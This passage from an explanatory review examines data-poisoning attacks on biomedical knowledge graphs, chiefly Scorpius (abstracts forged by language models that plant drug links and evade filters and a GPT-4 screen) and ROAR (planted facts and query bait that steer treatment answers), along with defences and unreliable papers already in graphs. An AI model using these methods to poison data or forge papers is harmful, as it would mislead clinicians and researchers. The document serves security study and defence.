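| (Pexatril, binds, TSN4) | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.049 | 0.715 | 0.035 |

The direct link would help Brenitol most, but it looks implausible because nothing in the graph connects the drug to the fever. The link between Pexatril and TSN4 looks plausible but would do little for Brenitol. Scorpius would therefore plant the link between Brenitol and the gene KRV1, which has the largest P + C, at 2.7. The candidate with the largest P + C always wins because the two sums in the formula are the same for every candidate.

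Yang and colleagues illustrate the method with pregabalin, a drug for nerve pain and epilepsy, and pterygium, a growth on the surface of the eye. The planted link connects pregabalin to the protein elastin. The forged abstract describes an experiment on the arteries of mice, so a specialist in eye disease would have no reason to read it.

The influence estimate requires trained embeddings, which an attacker can get by building a copy of the graph from the same public abstracts and software. A company's private graph would be harder to copy.

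### A filter for implausible links

The researchers tested Scorpius against a filter that removes suspicious links before the system ranks the drugs. The 2023 preprint by Yang and colleagues explains how it works. The filter collects the plausibility scores of all the links in the graph and of an equal number of random links that are absent from it. It rescales these scores to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, fits a bell curve to each group, and finds the boundary where the curves cross. It then converts each new link's rescaled score into a trust value between 0 and 1:

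trust = 1 / (1 + exp(boundary − score))

A link exactly on the boundary has a trust value of 0.5. The filter keeps links whose trust value exceeds a threshold of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, which the researchers call the low, medium and high defence levels. At the high level, a link must score at least 0.85 standard deviations above the boundary.

An invented example shows the weakness of the high level. If the average score is 0.8 for true links and −0.8 for random links, and the standard deviation within each group is 0.6, the boundary is 0.

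| Defence level | Threshold | True links kept | Random links kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.3 | 99.7% | 53% |
| Medium | 0.5 | 91% | 9% |
| High | 0.7 | 47% | 0.3% |

At the high level, the filter blocks nearly all the random links but also rejects more than half of the true ones. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this level identifies malicious links effectively but makes the graph's conclusions less accurate.

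Scorpius already tends to choose links that the filter will accept, because its concealing score is the same plausibility score that the filter uses. In the tests, the attacker also knows the filter and discards any candidate link it would reject. Against such an attacker, a stricter filter helps mainly by leaving fewer useful links to choose from.

### What one abstract achieved

Scorpius writes the abstract with two language models. ChatGPT drafts it around a sentence stating the chosen link, and BioBART, a smaller model trained on biomedical text, rewrites parts of the draft. The rewrite is needed partly because ChatGPT tended to rephrase the key sentence, which made the extraction software miss the link.

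According to Yang and colleagues, a single abstract moved 71.3% of drug–disease pairs from the top 1,000 to the top ten. They give this figure in the paper's abstract and introduction without stating the defence level. In their detailed results, they report substantial rises at the low and medium levels and a "less prominent" improvement at the high level. The 71.3% most likely refers to the low level, and it would be wrong to quote it as the success rate against a strict filter.

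The 71.3% is also higher than the 64.3% for a directly inserted link, even though the researchers treat direct insertion as the upper limit of what an abstract can achieve. The two percentages probably describe different sets of pairs. The wording suggests that the 71.3% covers only drugs that already ranked in the top 1,000, the top 6% of all drugs, while the 64.3% includes drugs of any starting rank. Scorpius also selects which link to add, and the best link may work better than one between the drug and the disease.

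When the attack targeted one disease, Scorpius's forged abstracts worked almost as well as inserting the chosen link directly into the knowledge graph, so the extraction software must usually have picked up the link. The abstracts also worked better than unedited ChatGPT output at all three defence levels, whether the underlying model was GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

Several companies use graphs of this kind to look for drugs. Yang and colleagues mention Standigm, whose graph has guided laboratory work on a lung disease, and MindRank, which used one in developing a drug candidate. A drug that a graph ranks first still has to go through laboratory tests and clinical trials, so at this stage a planted link would most likely waste money and time. The risk is more immediate when a graph is used to check facts. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and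 colleagues (2025) used biomedical knowledge graphs to screen the output of medical language models and caught 91.9% of the harmful content. If such a graph contained a planted link, the check could approve the false claim.

### Promoting a drug for every disease

An attacker might instead want a drug to look important in general. To measure this, Yang and colleagues used PageRank, the formula that Google originally used to rank web pages. A node has a high PageRank if other important nodes link to it:

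PR(v) = (1 − λ)/N + λ × Σ PR(u)/O(u)

N is the number of nodes in the graph, and the sum covers every node u with a link to v. O(u) is the number of links going out from u, so each node divides its importance equally among the nodes it links to. The constant λ is usually 0.85.

A planted link raises the drug's PageRank only if it points to the drug. If the link comes from node u, the drug gains roughly λ × PR(u)/(O(u) + 1), where the extra 1 is the new link itself. The best source is therefore a node with a high PageRank and few outgoing links. A node with a PageRank of 0.002 and 199 outgoing links would add only 0.0000085 to the drug's score. One with a PageRank of 0.0005 and four outgoing links would add 0.000085, which is about five times the average PageRank in a graph of 59,927 nodes.

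Scorpius uses this score in place of the influence estimate and combines it with the concealing score as before. The researchers tried to promote 400 randomly chosen drugs. The drugs rose further with each of the first few links, and the gains levelled off after ten links per drug. Four of the ten drugs that gained most reached the top ten with only four links each.

For those ten drugs, Scorpius kept choosing links from the same few diseases, including leukocytopenia (a shortage of white blood cells) and methemoglobinemia (a disorder of the blood's oxygen carrier). A graph's operator could calculate which nodes are most useful to an attacker and check new links from them by hand.

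One forged abstract fell further short of direct insertion here than it did with a single target disease. A version of GPT-3.5 that the researchers fine-tuned for the task performed about as well as Scorpius but cost nearly ten times as much.

PageRank is also a less convincing measure of harm because it reflects how central a drug is in the graph, regardless of what the drug treats. A researcher looking for a treatment would normally rank drugs for a specific disease, and a rise in PageRank would not necessarily change that ranking.

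### Which graphs and drugs are most vulnerable

Yang and colleagues built a second graph from a year of papers on the preprint server bioRxiv and cut the Medline graph to the same size, 15,142 nodes. The preprint graph was more vulnerable at all three defence levels when attacks targeted a single disease, but only at the low level when they targeted all diseases.

The researchers attribute the difference to the higher quality of peer-reviewed papers. But graphs with the same number of nodes can have different numbers of links. Medline covers decades of research, so its nodes probably had more links, making them harder to displace, and this alone could explain the result.

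The experiment also leaves out the most obvious benefit of peer review, that a reviewer might reject the forgery. The researchers added the abstract to the collection themselves, so no journal or preprint server had a chance to stop it. Checks on preprint servers may be weak. The Scientist describes a network of fake articles on the preprint server SSRN, the last four of which came down after the magazine questioned the publisher.

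Larger graphs were harder to poison. The researchers shrank the graph from about 60,000 nodes to 20,000 by repeatedly removing the nodes with the fewest links, while keeping all the drugs and the target diseases. They also enlarged it to 120,000 nodes by adding links from PrimeKG, which brought the number of node types to ten. At each size, they picked drugs with the same starting rank to keep the comparison fair. The most varied graph was the hardest to poison, but at the low defence level Scorpius still raised the drugs' ranks substantially.

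Rare drugs were easier to promote than common ones. So were new drugs, which the researchers simulated by deleting every link a drug had before attacking. Such a drug still has an embedding, because training uses it in corrupted copies of other triples, but it has no genuine triples to counteract a planted one.

The tests with a single target disease used the 80 most common drugs, which should be among the hardest to promote. An attacker who is selling a drug may well be promoting a new one, and the success rate could then be higher. Yang and colleagues also expect attackers to target new diseases because of the attention these receive, as COVID-19 did, but their method does not account for publication dates.

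### Screening the text with a language model

In the second defence, GPT-4 reads each abstract, without using the graph, and rejects harmful ones. GPT-4 could not reliably tell forged abstracts from real ones, and 78.2% of the forgeries passed even at the strict setting. A link extracted from an abstract that passes still enters the graph.

Yang and colleagues found that human evaluators also could not easily distinguish the forgeries from abstracts written by people. Their evidence on this point was weaker in the preprint because it relied on perplexity, which measures how predictable a text is to a language model. A predictable text can still contain claims that an expert would question.

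A forged abstract of this kind can be fluent and consistent and describe an ordinary experiment, so the text alone does not reveal that the experiment never happened. A better test would be to check whether the authors exist, whether they have released their data, or whether anyone else has found the same result, but neither defence does this.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now old models. Current models would write more convincing abstracts and might also screen them better, so the 78.2% is a poor guide to how a screen would perform today. Extraction methods have changed too. GNBR's method recognises only certain chains of words, and much of the work in Scorpius goes into preserving them. A graph builder that uses a language model to read papers, as MedKGent does, can recognise a claim in many wordings, which removes one of the attacker's main difficulties.

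More recent attacks target graphs that language models have extracted from text. *KEPo* (2026) adds texts that present a false claim as the latest development of a true one, and its tests include a medical dataset. *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (2025) edits existing text instead of adding documents. After changing 48 of the collection's 94,496 words, the attack succeeded on 93.1% of the questions it targeted.

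## Planted facts against diagnosis and treatment queries

Scorpius changes the ranking of drugs for a disease the user has named. A doctor often starts with a symptom instead and wants to know what treats the disease causing it. To answer, a system has to follow several links in a row. In 2023, Xi and colleagues published ROAR, an attack on such systems. It plants facts around a symptom so that questions mentioning the symptom lead to an answer the attacker chose.

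### How a system answers a multi-step query

A multi-step query starts from one or more known entities, the anchors. In "what treats the disease that presents with a sore throat?", the anchor is the sore throat. The disease is a variable, because the query requires that one exists but does not name it. In logical notation, the query asks for every T such that

∃D: presents in(sore throat, D) ∧ treated by(D, T)

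where ∃ means "there exists" and ∧ means "and". A doctor who also enters a fever adds a second anchor, and D must then fit both symptoms.

*Embedding Logical Queries on Knowledge Graphs* (Hamilton, Bajaj and colleagues, 2018) introduced GQE, a method that answers such queries with two operations on embeddings. Projection follows a relation by multiplying the current embedding q by a matrix R learned for that relation, giving q′ = Rq. Intersection combines several conditions on the same variable. It passes each embedding through a small neural network, takes the average or minimum across the embeddings in each position, and multiplies the result by another learned matrix. After the last step, the system returns the entities whose embeddings point in nearly the same direction as the query's. Computation grows only linearly with the number of links in the query.

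GQE represents all the diseases that cause a sore throat by a single point. Ren, Hu and Leskovec (2020), in *Query2box*, replaced the point with a box, since a box can contain many entities. Each box has a centre and an offset, which is the distance from the centre to each side. Projection adds the relation's centre and offset to those of the box, so the box moves and grows. Intersection takes a weighted average of the centres and makes the new offset smaller than any of the old ones. The entities inside the final box are the answers, and the system ranks them by

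distance = distance outside the box + α × distance inside the box

where α is between 0 and 1, so that distance inside the box counts for less.

A third approach, described in *Complex Query Answering with Neural Link Predictors* (2020), needs no special training on multi-step queries. It scores each link with an ordinary link predictor and combines the scores. A planted fact that raises the score of one link therefore raises the score of every chain that uses the link. One link is often enough to decide the answer, since up to 98% of the queries of some types in two standard benchmarks require predicting only a single missing link, according to *CQD-SHAP* (2025).

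### How moving a symptom changes the treatment

Suppose a doctor asks what treats the disease that presents with both night tremor and grey rash. Night tremor has the embedding (1, 1) and grey rash (2, 0). The relation "presents in" has centre (2, 3) and offset (1, 1), so projection gives two boxes, centred on (3, 4) and (4, 3). If both boxes count equally and intersection halves the offset, the combined box is centred on (3.5, 3.5) and extends 0.5 in each direction. Marlow fever, at (3.4, 3.6), is inside it.

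The relation "treated by" has centre (4, −1) and offset (0.5, 0.5). The final box is therefore centred on (7.5, 2.5) and extends 1 in each direction. It contains Pexatril, at (7.3, 2.7), but not Brenitol, at (9.5, 2.5).

Now suppose that planted facts about night tremor move its embedding to (3, 1), while everything else stays where it was. The combined box moves to (4.5, 3.5) and no longer contains Marlow fever. The final box moves to (8.5, 2.5), which is closer to Brenitol than to Pexatril. These are the distances with α = 0.2:

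| Query | Pexatril | Brenitol |
|---|---|---|
| Two symptoms, clean graph | 0.08 | 1.20 |
| Two symptoms, poisoned graph | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Five symptoms, poisoned graph | 0.16 | 0.80 |

The last row assumes that the doctor enters three more symptoms, that all five count equally, and that the combined box starts in the same place. Night tremor then has a fifth of the influence instead of half, and Pexatril stays ahead.

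### How ROAR chooses the facts

In the main version of the attack, the attacker picks a trigger and the answer that all queries matching it should return. The trigger could be, for example, any query that goes from "sore throat" to a disease and then to a treatment. ROAR then works in four steps.

1. The attacker builds a surrogate, a stand-in for the real system, by training a model on questions and answers sampled from a partial copy of the graph.
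2. The attacker works out where the embeddings of the anchor and its neighbours would have to be for the attack to succeed. All other embeddings stay fixed.
3. The attacker looks for triples that would pull the embeddings there during training.
4. The attacker gets these triples into the real graph, for instance through an open source that its builders copy.

The second step minimises a loss with two parts:

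loss = average distance from the target queries to the attacker's answer + λ × average distance from other queries to their correct answers

The first part makes the attack work, and the second keeps it hidden. A larger λ better protects the other queries, such as those about related symptoms, but weakens the attack somewhat.

The third step is needed because an attacker cannot edit embeddings directly, only triples. For each entity that has to move, ROAR tries every relation and every possible object. Like Scorpius, it drops any triple that would fail a basic type check. It then scores how well each remaining triple fits the new position:

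fit(s, r, o) = −distance(projection of s along r, o)

In the example, the attacker wants night tremor at (3, 1). Projecting from there along "presents in" gives a box centred on (5, 4), so the best facts to plant would link night tremor by "presents in" to diseases near (5, 4). Training on those facts pulls the symptom towards (3, 1), and none of them has to include Brenitol or Marlow fever. ROAR plants the highest-scoring triples, up to its budget.

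An attacker who only wants to spoil the correct answers changes the first part of the loss so that it pushes the target queries away from their correct answers instead of towards an answer the attacker chose.

### The medical test

Xi and colleagues built a medical graph of about 85,000 entities and 5.6 million facts from the parts of DRKG that come from DrugBank, GNBR and Hetionet. They trained GQE on it and attacked two kinds of query about sore throats. The attack aimed to make treatment queries return throat lozenges and diagnosis queries return a cold, both of which the clean system ranked low. The surrogate contained half of the graph's facts, and the attack could plant at most 100 facts.

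They also tested a second attack, in which the attacker leaves the graph unchanged and adds up to two pieces of misleading evidence, or "bait", to the query. The table shows Hits@5, which in the first two rows is the share of queries with the attacker's answer in the top five. In the last two rows, it is the share with a correct answer in the top five, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

| Goal | No attack | Planted facts | Bait | Both |
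|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promote throat lozenges as the treatment | 10% | 86% | 94% | 97% |
| Promote a cold as the diagnosis | 2% | 37% | 42% | 52% |
| Spoil the correct treatment | 78% | 68% | 60% | 45% |
| Spoil the correct diagnosis | 66% | 44% | 19% | 1% |

The paper's abstract and introduction describe the attack as highly effective, and the introduction gives a success rate of over 97% for medical treatments. The attack reaches that rate only with both planted facts and bait in the query. With planted facts alone, the rate is 86%.

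The 86% figure also counts any place in the top five. Planted facts alone gave the lozenges an MRR of 0.59. Together, the two figures imply that the lozenges ranked first in at least 27% of queries, if all their other top-five placings were second places, and at most 52%, if those placings were all fifth. A system that displays only its best answer would therefore have recommended lozenges in about a quarter to a half of the queries.

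*Towards Robust Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs* (Xi, Pang and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the work, reported success rates above 99% for both drug repurposing and cyber-threat analysis. It explained the method for an attacker who knows the whole model. The 2023 figures are lower, but they are for an attacker who knows much less.

For comparison, Xi and colleagues adapted two of the attacks on single links, with the same budget. The better one got the lozenges into the top five in 36% of queries, and the other had no effect. Both move the anchor towards the attacker's answer without accounting for the queries in between. They also lowered Hits@5 on other treatment queries by 4 and 8 percentage points, while ROAR's planted facts lowered it by 1.

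Throat lozenges are reasonable to offer for a sore throat, so the test does not show that an attacker could get a dangerous or unrelated drug recommended. The best evidence that the answer can be unrelated comes from a test on Freebase, the graph of general facts, where the attacker wanted queries about an edition linked to "Doctor of Medicine" to return *The Communist Manifesto*. Planted facts alone raised the book's Hits@5 from 0% to 62%.

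Spoiling correct treatments was much harder than promoting a false one. Xi and colleagues point out that each treatment in the graph connects to 16.2 diagnoses on average, so a correct drug probably keeps plenty of support after the planted facts move one symptom. The scoring also makes promotion easier, because the lozenges have to displace only one of the top five drugs and the correct treatment may stay on the list, whereas spoiling the query requires pushing the correct treatment off it.

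The attack also worked when the disease was missing from the graph. Xi and colleagues deleted a quarter of the diagnoses and asked about treatments for them, which the system estimates from similar diseases. Planted facts raised the lozenges' Hits@5 from 8% to 69%.

Bait did better than planted facts throughout, probably because ROAR tailors it to each query. That tailoring makes bait less realistic in medicine. In the paper's main example, a malware author modifies the program to show extra behaviour, which a security analyst then includes in the query. Malware authors know what their own programs do and can guess what an analyst will ask. To do the same in a clinic, an attacker would have to get a false symptom or test result into a patient's record and predict the rest of the query. The results with planted facts alone are therefore more useful for a medical graph.

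### How many facts, and how much of the graph

When Xi and colleagues combined planted facts with bait, 50 to 100 facts and one or two pieces of bait came close to the best result. With 200 facts, the attack that promotes a chosen answer became less effective. ROAR scores each fact separately and picks the highest-scoring ones, so a long list can include facts that work against each other. Without bait, an attacker may need more facts to reach the best result.

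One hundred facts are less than 0.002% of the medical graph, but if each forged paper yielded one triple, ROAR would need 100 papers to plant them. Scorpius needs only one forged abstract. ROAR's papers would also all be about one symptom or its close neighbours, and such a cluster of new claims might attract attention. ROAR's tests avoid this problem by inserting the triples directly.

The surrogate does not have to be complete. In the medical tests, the attack worked nearly as well with half of the graph's facts as with all of them, but its effectiveness fell sharply once the surrogate had less than about 30%. For the cyber-threat graph, the attack worked nearly as well with 70% of the facts, and its effectiveness fell sharply below 50%. Xi and colleagues made each surrogate by deleting facts at random from the real graph, so the remaining facts matched exactly. An attacker who rebuilt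 a company's private graph from public sources would get different names, extra facts and gaps in particular subjects, and would probably do worse with the same overlap.

Guessing the wrong type of model weakened the attack more. When the surrogate used Query2Box and the real system used GQE, planted facts raised Hits@5 by 50 percentage points instead of 76 for the lozenges, and by 15 instead of 35 for the cold.

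Xi and colleagues also suggest, but did not test, that an attacker without a copy of the knowledge graph could build one through a public query service by asking which entities link to a known entity, then asking the same about each of those.

### Longer queries and extra conditions

Xi and colleagues tested the effect of a query's structure only on the cyber-threat graph, mostly with planted facts and bait together. The attack weakened as they added conditions to the query. Each condition pulls the answer towards its correct position, as the three extra symptoms do in the example above.

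Adding steps to a query, by contrast, made planted facts more effective. Each projection introduces a small error, so a long chain of links constrains the answer only loosely, and a short trigger elsewhere in the same query can influence it more. But a longer trigger made planted facts less effective, because ROAR plants them close to the anchor and their influence fades with each step towards the answer.

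This suggests that a doctor who enters five findings is safer than one who enters a single symptom, although nobody has checked this on the medical graph. The number of steps in a query is a poor predictor of its vulnerability on that graph. A treatment query has one more step than a diagnosis query, yet planted facts were far better at promoting a false treatment than a false diagnosis. On the cyber-threat graph, the extra step made little difference: Hits@5 was 59% for the longer queries and 55% for the shorter ones. Xi and colleagues attribute this to how the graphs are connected, since most fixes in the cyber-threat graph belong to a single vulnerability.

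### Filtering out facts that fit badly

The first defence that Xi and colleagues tried is a filter. They reasoned that planted facts should fit poorly with the genuine facts around them, so they scored every triple with the same formula that ROAR uses and deleted those with the lowest scores. This is how deletion affected Hits@5 on queries that the attacker was not targeting:

| Share of facts deleted | Diagnosis | Cyber vulnerability | Freebase |
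|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87% | 100% | 70% |
| 10% | 84% | 93% | 66% |
| 30% | 67% | 72% | 48% |

The filter weakened the attack, but it also lowered the system's ordinary accuracy. When the filter deleted 30% of facts instead of 10%, the Hits@5 of the attacker's answer on vulnerability queries fell by 23 percentage points for an attacker using only planted facts. The system's ordinary accuracy on the same kind of query fell by 21 points.

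Deleting 30% of the medical graph is probably not worthwhile, because it removes about 1.7 million facts to catch 100. Even if the filter caught all 100, more than 99.99% of the deleted facts would be ones the attacker did not plant. It probably won't catch them all, because ROAR, like Scorpius, picks facts that score well on the filter's own measure. Those scores come from the surrogate, so they will not match the defender's exactly, but training on the planted facts also moves the real embeddings to fit them. Other detectors use evidence that the attacker has not already optimised against.

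### Training on manipulated queries

The second defence is adversarial training. For each training query, Xi and colleagues used ROAR to generate a version with bait, paired it with the original correct answer, and trained the system on both versions. The system learns to give the same answer with or without the misleading evidence. This weakened attacks that promote a chosen answer, especially when the training queries contained more bait than the attacker used. It was much less effective against attacks that only try to spoil the answer, because those can succeed with many different wrong answers, not just one particular entity.

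Adversarial training cannot stop planted facts. When an attacker poisons the graph, the doctor's query is ordinary and contains nothing for the system to ignore. The false information is in the embedding of the symptom, which the system learned from the graph. The training could reinforce the false information, because its questions and answers also come from the graph. If a planted fact links night tremor to the wrong disease, some of those answers will be wrong.

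Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues argue that these embedding-based defences don't help when an AI agent queries the graph directly. This is true of adversarial training, because there is no model of the query to train. It is less clear for the filter, because an operator could train embeddings just to decide which facts to delete, though this would delete just as many genuine facts.

### Attacks on exact queries and on the question

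Systems that look up exact matches are easier to break by deletion, because an exact query cannot fill in a missing fact as an embedding model might. *LoSA* (Pokharel, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on a system that translates a question into SPARQL and runs it on DBpedia or Wikidata. The attack finds triples that contain the correct answer and a relation from the query, then deletes a limited number of them.

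Pokharel and colleagues call this a black-box attack because the attacker knows nothing about how the question-answering system works inside, although the attacker must still be able to delete triples from the graph. They count any change in the answer as a success, so unlike ROAR, the attack does not have to produce a particular false answer.

Rewording a question can also cause wrong answers, without any change to the graph. In *Query-Side Attacks on GNN-Based KGQA*, Kumar and Mishra (2026) restructured questions without changing the correct answers, then tested systems that retrieve a small part of the graph and reason over it with a neural network. More than 99% of the resulting loss of accuracy came from retrieving the wrong part of the graph, even though the correct answer was present in 74% of the retrieved parts. When retrieval worked properly, the network was nearly as accurate as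 before. ROAR attacks queries that are already in logical form, but these questions were in natural language, so a system that accepts plain questions has this weakness in addition to any planted facts.

Alizadeh Noughabi, Zarrinkalam and Dehghantanha (2026) propose a defence layer for GraphRAG that splits a question into single steps, checks the facts retrieved for each, and removes suspicious ones before the language model writes an answer. GQE and Query2Box would be harder to protect this way because they pass an embedding from one step to the next and don't retrieve individual facts to check.

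## Unreliable papers already inside biomedical graphs

The Scorpius and ROAR studies planted false facts in graphs built for their experiments. Biomedical graphs in everyday use also contain claims from unreliable papers, which got there without an attack. Extraction software processes the papers listed in PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, without checking whether anyone reviewed them properly or whether the experiments took place.

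### Papers from suspected predatory journals

The best-measured example is SemMedDB, a database of triples that the US National Library of Medicine (NLM) extracted from PubMed with a program called SemRep (Kilicoglu, Rosemblat and colleagues, *Broad-coverage biomedical relation extraction with SemRep*, 2020). *Predatory Medicine* (Saini and Saxena, 2022) measured how much of SemMedDB came from predatory journals, which charge authors to publish and do little or no peer review.

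There is no standard definition of a predatory journal, so they relied on lists. They started with one by Jeffrey Beall, who first raised the problem around 2008. They compared it with a more recent list, then searched PubMed for the journals named and found 47,051 papers. They looked for those papers in a version of SemMedDB that covers PubMed up to June 2018. About 0.26% of its triples (256,641 of 97,772,561) came from the suspect journals.

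The same papers make up only 0.15% of those in the database. Each supplied 5.7 triples on average, compared with 3.4 for all papers. One likely reason is that PubMed lists many older papers without an abstract, while most predatory journals are recent.

The true share of false triples could be lower or higher than 0.26%. It could be lower because a paper in a journal that skips peer review may still report a real experiment correctly. Saini and Saxena also examined CancerMine, a database of links between genes and cancers that software extracts from papers. For the link that names the gene MYCN as a driver of neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer, 33 of the 164 supporting papers came from suspect journals, but MYCN's role is well established and the other 131 papers support it too. The true share could be higher because the 0.26% leaves out every false claim in a journal that is not on the lists.

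An average over the whole database also doesn't show which claims depend on a single paper. CancerMine's only source for the claim that the gene ALK drives small cell lung cancer was a paper in a suspect journal. If that paper is wrong, no other paper in the database contradicts it. Suspect journals published 4.6% of the papers behind CancerMine's links, about 30 times their share of the papers in SemMedDB.

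### From PubMed to a drug-finding tool

Saini and Saxena next looked for the suspect papers in four graphs from a US National Institutes of Health (NIH) programme. The largest, SemMed, comes from SemMedDB.

| Graph | Rows | Rows from suspect journals | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemMed | 44,245,576 | 164,324 | 0.37% |
| Robokop | 5,367,905 | 5,676 | 0.11% |
| Orange | 836,118 | 287 | 0.03% |
| Rtx | 7,664 | 99 | 1.29% |

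The mediKanren tool reasons over these graphs to suggest existing drugs for patients with rare or undiagnosed diseases. Saini and Saxena tested two prototypes. For the first, they chose 25 medical terms and gave the tool a separate sample of triples for each, usually 100 from suspect journals and 100 from others. When they asked about one condition that the cancer drug imatinib treats, the tool listed eight papers, five of them from suspect journals. Because the samples were half suspect by design, that proportion doesn't show how often a real user would encounter such papers.

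The second prototype ran on the four complete graphs, and papers from suspect journals again appeared in its output. This is better evidence that such papers reach users, but Saini and Saxena did not report how often they appeared or whether any suggested drug changed. The mediKanren team acknowledged the problem and said it was investigating.

### What happens when a journal retracts a paper

When a journal retracts a paper, it publishes a notice, and PubMed marks the paper's record. Neither step changes a triple that software has already extracted from the paper. The graph's maintainers must match the papers cited in the graph against a list of retractions, decide whether other evidence supports each affected triple, and release a corrected version. The matching is impossible if the graph does not record which paper each triple came from. Even after the correction, anyone who copied the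 old version has to update their copy, and an embedding model trained on the triple will reflect it until someone retrains the model.

Software that rereads a retracted abstract will usually extract the same triple. *The landscape of biomedical research* examined 11,998 retracted papers from PubMed and found words such as "retracted" or "withdrawn" in only 242 of the abstracts. Because most retracted abstracts lack such words, Saini and Saxena probably undercounted retracted papers in SemMedDB when they searched for the label "Retracted:" and found 398 triples. PubMed listed 8,289 retractions at the time, which would mean about 28,000 triples at 3.4 per paper, although some of those papers were too recent to be in the database. Saini and Saxena did not trace retracted papers into the four NIH graphs or check for them in mediKanren's output.

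NLM is unlikely to correct SemMedDB now. Its *SemMedDB Database Download* describes the current release as final, and NLM stopped maintaining the database at the end of 2024. The release contains 130,480,195 triples and covers PubMed up to 8 May 2024. The release notes do not mention removing retracted papers. *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted* (Zhu, Jia and Leung, 2024) found a median of 22 months between publication and retraction. At that pace, a faulty paper published in May 2024 would be retracted in March 2026, more than a year after maintenance ended.

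Researchers still build on the database. *A knowledge graph–driven literature-based discovery framework for drug repurposing in aplastic anaemia* uses its 2024 release to look for treatments for a rare blood disorder. Translator, an NIH system that combines many biomedical graphs, also includes part of SemMedDB. NCATS Translator's *SemMedDB Minimal Reference Ingest Guide (RIG)* lists filters that drop triples if they have no supporting publication, use relations outside a chosen set, break the type rules or pointlessly link an entity to itself. None of the listed filters removes retracted papers or takes account of the journal. Every remaining triple keeps its list of publications, so the developers could add such a filter without repeating the extraction.

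### Databases that check for retractions

Zhu and colleagues found the same problem in databases of microRNAs, short molecules that regulate genes. As of October 2021, 116 of the 8,660 papers behind miRTarBase and 251 of the 19,281 behind the Human MicroRNA Disease Database had been retracted. Both databases treated data from these papers like any other data. The share of retracted papers, about 1.3% in each, is high partly because microRNA research has had unusually many retractions.

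Reactome, a database of biological reactions that experts curate by hand, revises or removes entries that rely on retracted papers. In *The Reactome Knowledgebase 2026*, Ragueneau, Gong and colleagues (2025) describe scripts that check its references against PubMed and the database of Retraction Watch, a news site that tracks retractions. The team found 62 retracted papers among 39,806 references (0.16%) and judged 51 of them unusable. Of the 90 reactions affected, the curators revised 66, removed 18 and left six unchanged.

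Most of the reactions therefore survived the loss of a source. Ragueneau and colleagues credit the small impact to two older policies. Reactome cites a few authoritative papers for each process instead of everything published on it, and it relies on at least two independent expert views where possible. A graph built from triples extracted from all of PubMed is not selective in this way, so there would be far more to review.

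In *Retracted articles in Wikidata*, Willighagen (2025) counted 499 Wikidata statements that cite retracted articles. Wikidata also records which articles have been retracted, so anyone copying medical facts from it can use a query to exclude these statements. Willighagen says that the curators of WikiPathways, another open database, use retraction data in their work.

Even a careful maintainer depends on incomplete lists of retracted papers. *Reducing the residue of retractions in evidence synthesis* compares more than 36,000 retractions in the Retraction Watch database with just over 13,000 in PubMed, and describes both counts as probably too low. The gap is partly because Retraction Watch covers fields outside medicine, but bibliographic databases also disagree about whether a particular paper has been retracted.

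### Paper mills

Many unreliable papers now come from paper mills, businesses that produce manuscripts and sell authorship of them. By the end of October 2026, the Retraction Watch database contained 62,735 retracted papers, and its staff had linked 11,716 of them to paper mills, according to *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (2026).

Retractions cover only the papers that someone has caught. *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* (Scancar, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many remain. The team trained a language model on the titles and abstracts of 2,202 retracted paper-mill papers and an equal number of presumably genuine ones, then used it to screen 2,647,471 cancer papers published between 1999 and 2024. The model flagged 261,245 of them (9.87%), including 22% of stomach cancer papers and 20% of liver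 cancer papers.

A flag means the text resembles the retracted papers, which is weaker than evidence of fraud. Scancar and colleagues calculate that if a tenth of cancer papers came from mills, about 30% of the flags would be wrong. The papers they presumed genuine came mostly from leading journals and from countries with few known paper-mill cases, so the model may do worse on ordinary papers. Even if half the flags were wrong, about 130,000 correctly flagged cancer papers would remain, nearly three times the number of papers that Saini and Saxena found in predatory journals across all of PubMed.

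Lists of bad journals would miss many of these papers. In 2022, the model flagged more than a tenth of the cancer papers in the top 10% of journals by impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal.

Paper mills probably write from templates, changing the name of the gene or the disease from one paper to the next. Once extraction software recognises a template's sentence pattern, it will extract a new triple each time the name changes. Repetition also makes a false claim look better supported. For example, MedKGent could count two papers from one mill as independent confirmation when it calculates confidence scores.

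People who read papers professionally also rely on unreliable ones. Retraction Watch's *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (2026) describes an analysis of nearly 2,000 papers with at least one author from the "Pharmakon Neuroscience Network", a scheme for selling authorship rather than a real research network. Patents, clinical guidelines and policy documents frequently cite these papers. A curated graph that takes its facts from guidelines could therefore contain a paper mill's claim attributed to a much more respectable source.

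### Machine-written papers

Rejecting every paper written with a language model would now exclude most of the literature. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, tracked words that language models overuse in 1.2 million open-access papers. They estimate that 89% of papers from December 2025 had help from a language model somewhere in the text. This figure includes papers whose authors only wanted their English corrected, so it doesn't measure how many papers are false.

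Invented references are a clearer sign of carelessness. Lin (2026) reports in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* that in May 2026 *The Lancet* published an audit of about 2.5 million biomedical papers. Fabricated references rose from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 in early 2026, and journals had not corrected or retracted 98.4% of the affected papers. An invented reference shows that neither the authors nor the reviewers checked that part of the paper, though it does not add a false triple by itself, since extraction software works on the paper's text.

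### Deliberate seeding

In early 2024, a Swedish team tested whether chatbots would repeat a made-up disease. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake*, the team described "bixonimania" in two blog posts and two preprints, whose lead author's name translates as "lying loser". Chatbots began to present the disease as real. The researcher Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American, in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, that she had invented a university and an author because such sources carry more weight, and that she had not expected preprints to count for so much.

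The claim also got into the peer-reviewed literature. According to *'Bixonimania' Is a Fake Disease*, three researchers in India cited the preprints as genuine in a paper in the journal *Cureus*, which later retracted it. Forged preprints can therefore lead to a peer-reviewed paper by real authors, which many graph builders would accept. None of these accounts covers whether the disease ended up in a knowledge graph.

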